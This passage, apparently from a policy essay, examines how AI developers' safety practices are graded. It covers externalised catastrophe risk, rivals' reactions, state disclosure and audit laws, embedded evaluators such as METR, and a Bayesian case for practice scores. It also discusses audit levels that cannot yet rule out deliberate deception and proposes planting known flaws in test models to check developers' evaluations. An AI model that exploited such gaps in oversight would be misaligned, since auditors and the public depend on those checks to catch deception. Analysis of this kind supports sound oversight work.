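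If that happens, the old confusion between risk to the company and effect on the world will probably return. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as:

value = expected return − (aversion to risk × variability of returns)

Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, but would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year, while the company's own expected loss is $50 million. An investor or insurer who looked only at the company's losses would count one-twentieth of the expected harm. This gap is a good reason not to rely on markets alone to protect society, and Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets are enough.

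### When rivals matter more than the company

A company's net effect includes its influence on other companies' conduct, most of which a practice score leaves out. This omission is manageable for a cement maker, because the harm its competitors can do is roughly limited by how much cement they sell. But an AI developer hurrying to catch up could in principle cause a catastrophe that affects everyone, so a developer's influence on its rivals may outweigh anything it does internally.

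In the invented example below, a developer with four rivals improves its safeguards, which cuts its own annual risk of causing a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

| Change in annual risk, in percentage points | If rivals cut corners to keep up | If rivals copy the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Four rivals together | 4 × 0.05 = +0.2 | 4 × −0.05 = −0.2 |
| Total | +0.1 | −0.3 |

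The developer would deserve the same higher grade in both cases. No one has measured these reactions, so the claim that they dominate is an inference. But developers' statements suggest they watch one another closely. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. All the proposals depend on several companies in several countries stopping at once, on terms others can verify. None of the companies promised to go first.

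Raters of ordinary companies can reduce the problem by comparing firms in the same narrow industry, since customers who leave a dirty cement maker for a cleaner one reduce emissions. This is less reliable for AI, because customers who switch to the most careful developer also give it money to train more capable models, which may push the others to go faster. An index could at least report conduct that affects rivals directly, such as lobbying on safety laws or a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a competitor does.

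### New laws and outsiders inside the companies

Scorers have had to rely on what developers choose to publish, which is not necessarily what matters most. Among developers of general-purpose AI, disclosure did not follow the severity of the risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reports that they acknowledged discrimination far more often (85%) than misalignment (15%), the risk that AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend.

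American states have begun to require more of AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the disclosure rules in New York and California and mentions a similar law in Illinois. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

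Two developers have also given independent evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other research organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

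| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, including for models that a company uses only internally; incidents, within 15 days | Whether the framework works; incidents that officials do not make public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frameworks of developers with more than $500 million in revenue; critical incidents, within 72 hours | Much the same, and the frameworks of smaller developers |
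| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | An independent auditor's findings every year, from 2028 | Anything the auditor does not see or the company does not have to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | How the company behaves day to day | Passages that Anthropic redacts, though it can't veto a report |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | Findings within an agreed scope | Matters outside that scope; confidential details; findings whose publication OpenAI has asked to delay |

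California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine could encourage vaguer promises, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise to test every model for a month before release. SaferAI gives lower scores for discretionary wording, so its ratings may counteract this side effect.

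Reporting deadlines are limited because a company can report only what it recognises. OpenAI's leaders, for example, did not understand the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in. A 72-hour deadline cannot fix that, though it may give companies a reason to get such warnings to someone who will act on them.

The value of the Illinois audits will depend on how much auditors can examine. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the first to be the best of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. An audit in 2028 may therefore be more likely to detect careless mistakes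 than deliberate deception.

If auditors just verify a company's claims, a developer that claims only to have "thought about safety" will pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well.

Auditors also need to be independent. Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting. The American aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management. Like the favouritism at Moody's and S&P, these cases support the conclusion that requiring a check achieves little if the checker needs the company's approval.

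The most important gap in the indices is that scorers cannot check whether companies do what they report, and the embedded evaluators may fill it. Someone inside the company could find out whether a planned test took place and what managers did with the result. METR works at both companies, so it can compare them by one standard, though any blind spot in its approach will affect both.

Anthropic has likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, which overstates their independence. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. The two AI companies agreed to admit these evaluators and can presumably stop. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators depended on companies' goodwill, and the new agreements reduce that dependence without ending it.

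The evaluators also work only at the two developers that already top the index. If METR reports a near miss at Anthropic, the public will learn something about Anthropic that it could not learn about Mistral. Lowering Anthropic's grade for it would punish the company for letting METR in, while rewarding the access itself would be scoring disclosure again. A better index would show for every grade whether an outsider had verified the evidence.

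### Why practices may still be the best evidence

Despite these gaps, there is a case for grading practices before researchers can show that the grades predict something, because for rare and irreversible harms the proof may come too late to be useful. Brundage and colleagues note that safety engineers think enough attention to process can often prevent catastrophic accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the Chernobyl disaster on the reactor's design and on many human errors and breaches of the operating rules. An inspector could have noticed some of those faults before the explosion, but a count of previous explosions would not have revealed them.

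Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes the argument more precise:

odds that a developer is safe = odds before the evidence × (chance of the evidence if it is safe ÷ chance of the evidence if it is dangerous)

Suppose a safe developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a dangerous one has a 1% chance, and we start out thinking a developer is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The testing figures in the table are invented.

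| Evidence | Chance if safe | Chance if dangerous | Resulting probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years without a catastrophe | 99.5% | 95.1% | 51% |
| Thorough testing, when nobody gives grades for it | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Thorough testing on paper, once it earns a better grade | 90% | 85% | 51% |
| Thorough testing on paper, if troubled companies adopt it most | 80% | 90% | 47% |

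In the second row, a practice that dangerous developers follow half as often as safe ones is much more informative than a clean record. This is the best argument for an index like the Future of Life Institute's, and it holds even if the practice is an imperfect guide.

A practice is evidence of safety only if safe developers follow it more often than dangerous ones do, and the last two rows show how the grade itself can remove that difference. ESG ratings give some reason to worry about the last row, because Bams and van der Kroft found that companies with higher aspirations had larger environmental fines. If AI developers respond in the same way, good grades could make readers more confident in the more dangerous ones. Officials might then inspect those developers less, just as investors before 2008 stopped asking questions about AAA-rated debt.

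Graders themselves have expressed doubts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the first index's panel, told TIME that what companies were doing under the heading of safety was "not yet very effective". A company could get a good grade for that activity even if he was right. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" on AI Lab Watch and mostly saw it as a collection of information, though he considered the numbers much better than nothing. He seems right about their value to readers who check the information behind them. Whether they are also useful to readers who see only the total depends on the figures that nobody has for the table above.

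Researchers could get some of those figures without waiting for a disaster. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how people build a system and what it then does, and that few offer evidence that they work. Researchers could gather such evidence by hiding known flaws in test models and seeing whether a developer's usual checks find them. If companies with high grades for risk assessment caught eight planted flaws in ten and companies with low grades caught three, that would be evidence that the grades reflect how well companies find flaws.

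Companies already hire specialists to attack their computer networks for a similar reason. Brundage and colleagues point out that although a successful attack proves the defences are weak, a failed one does not prove that a better-equipped attacker would also fail. Planted flaws would be limited in the same way, since they would cover only the dangers someone had thought of.
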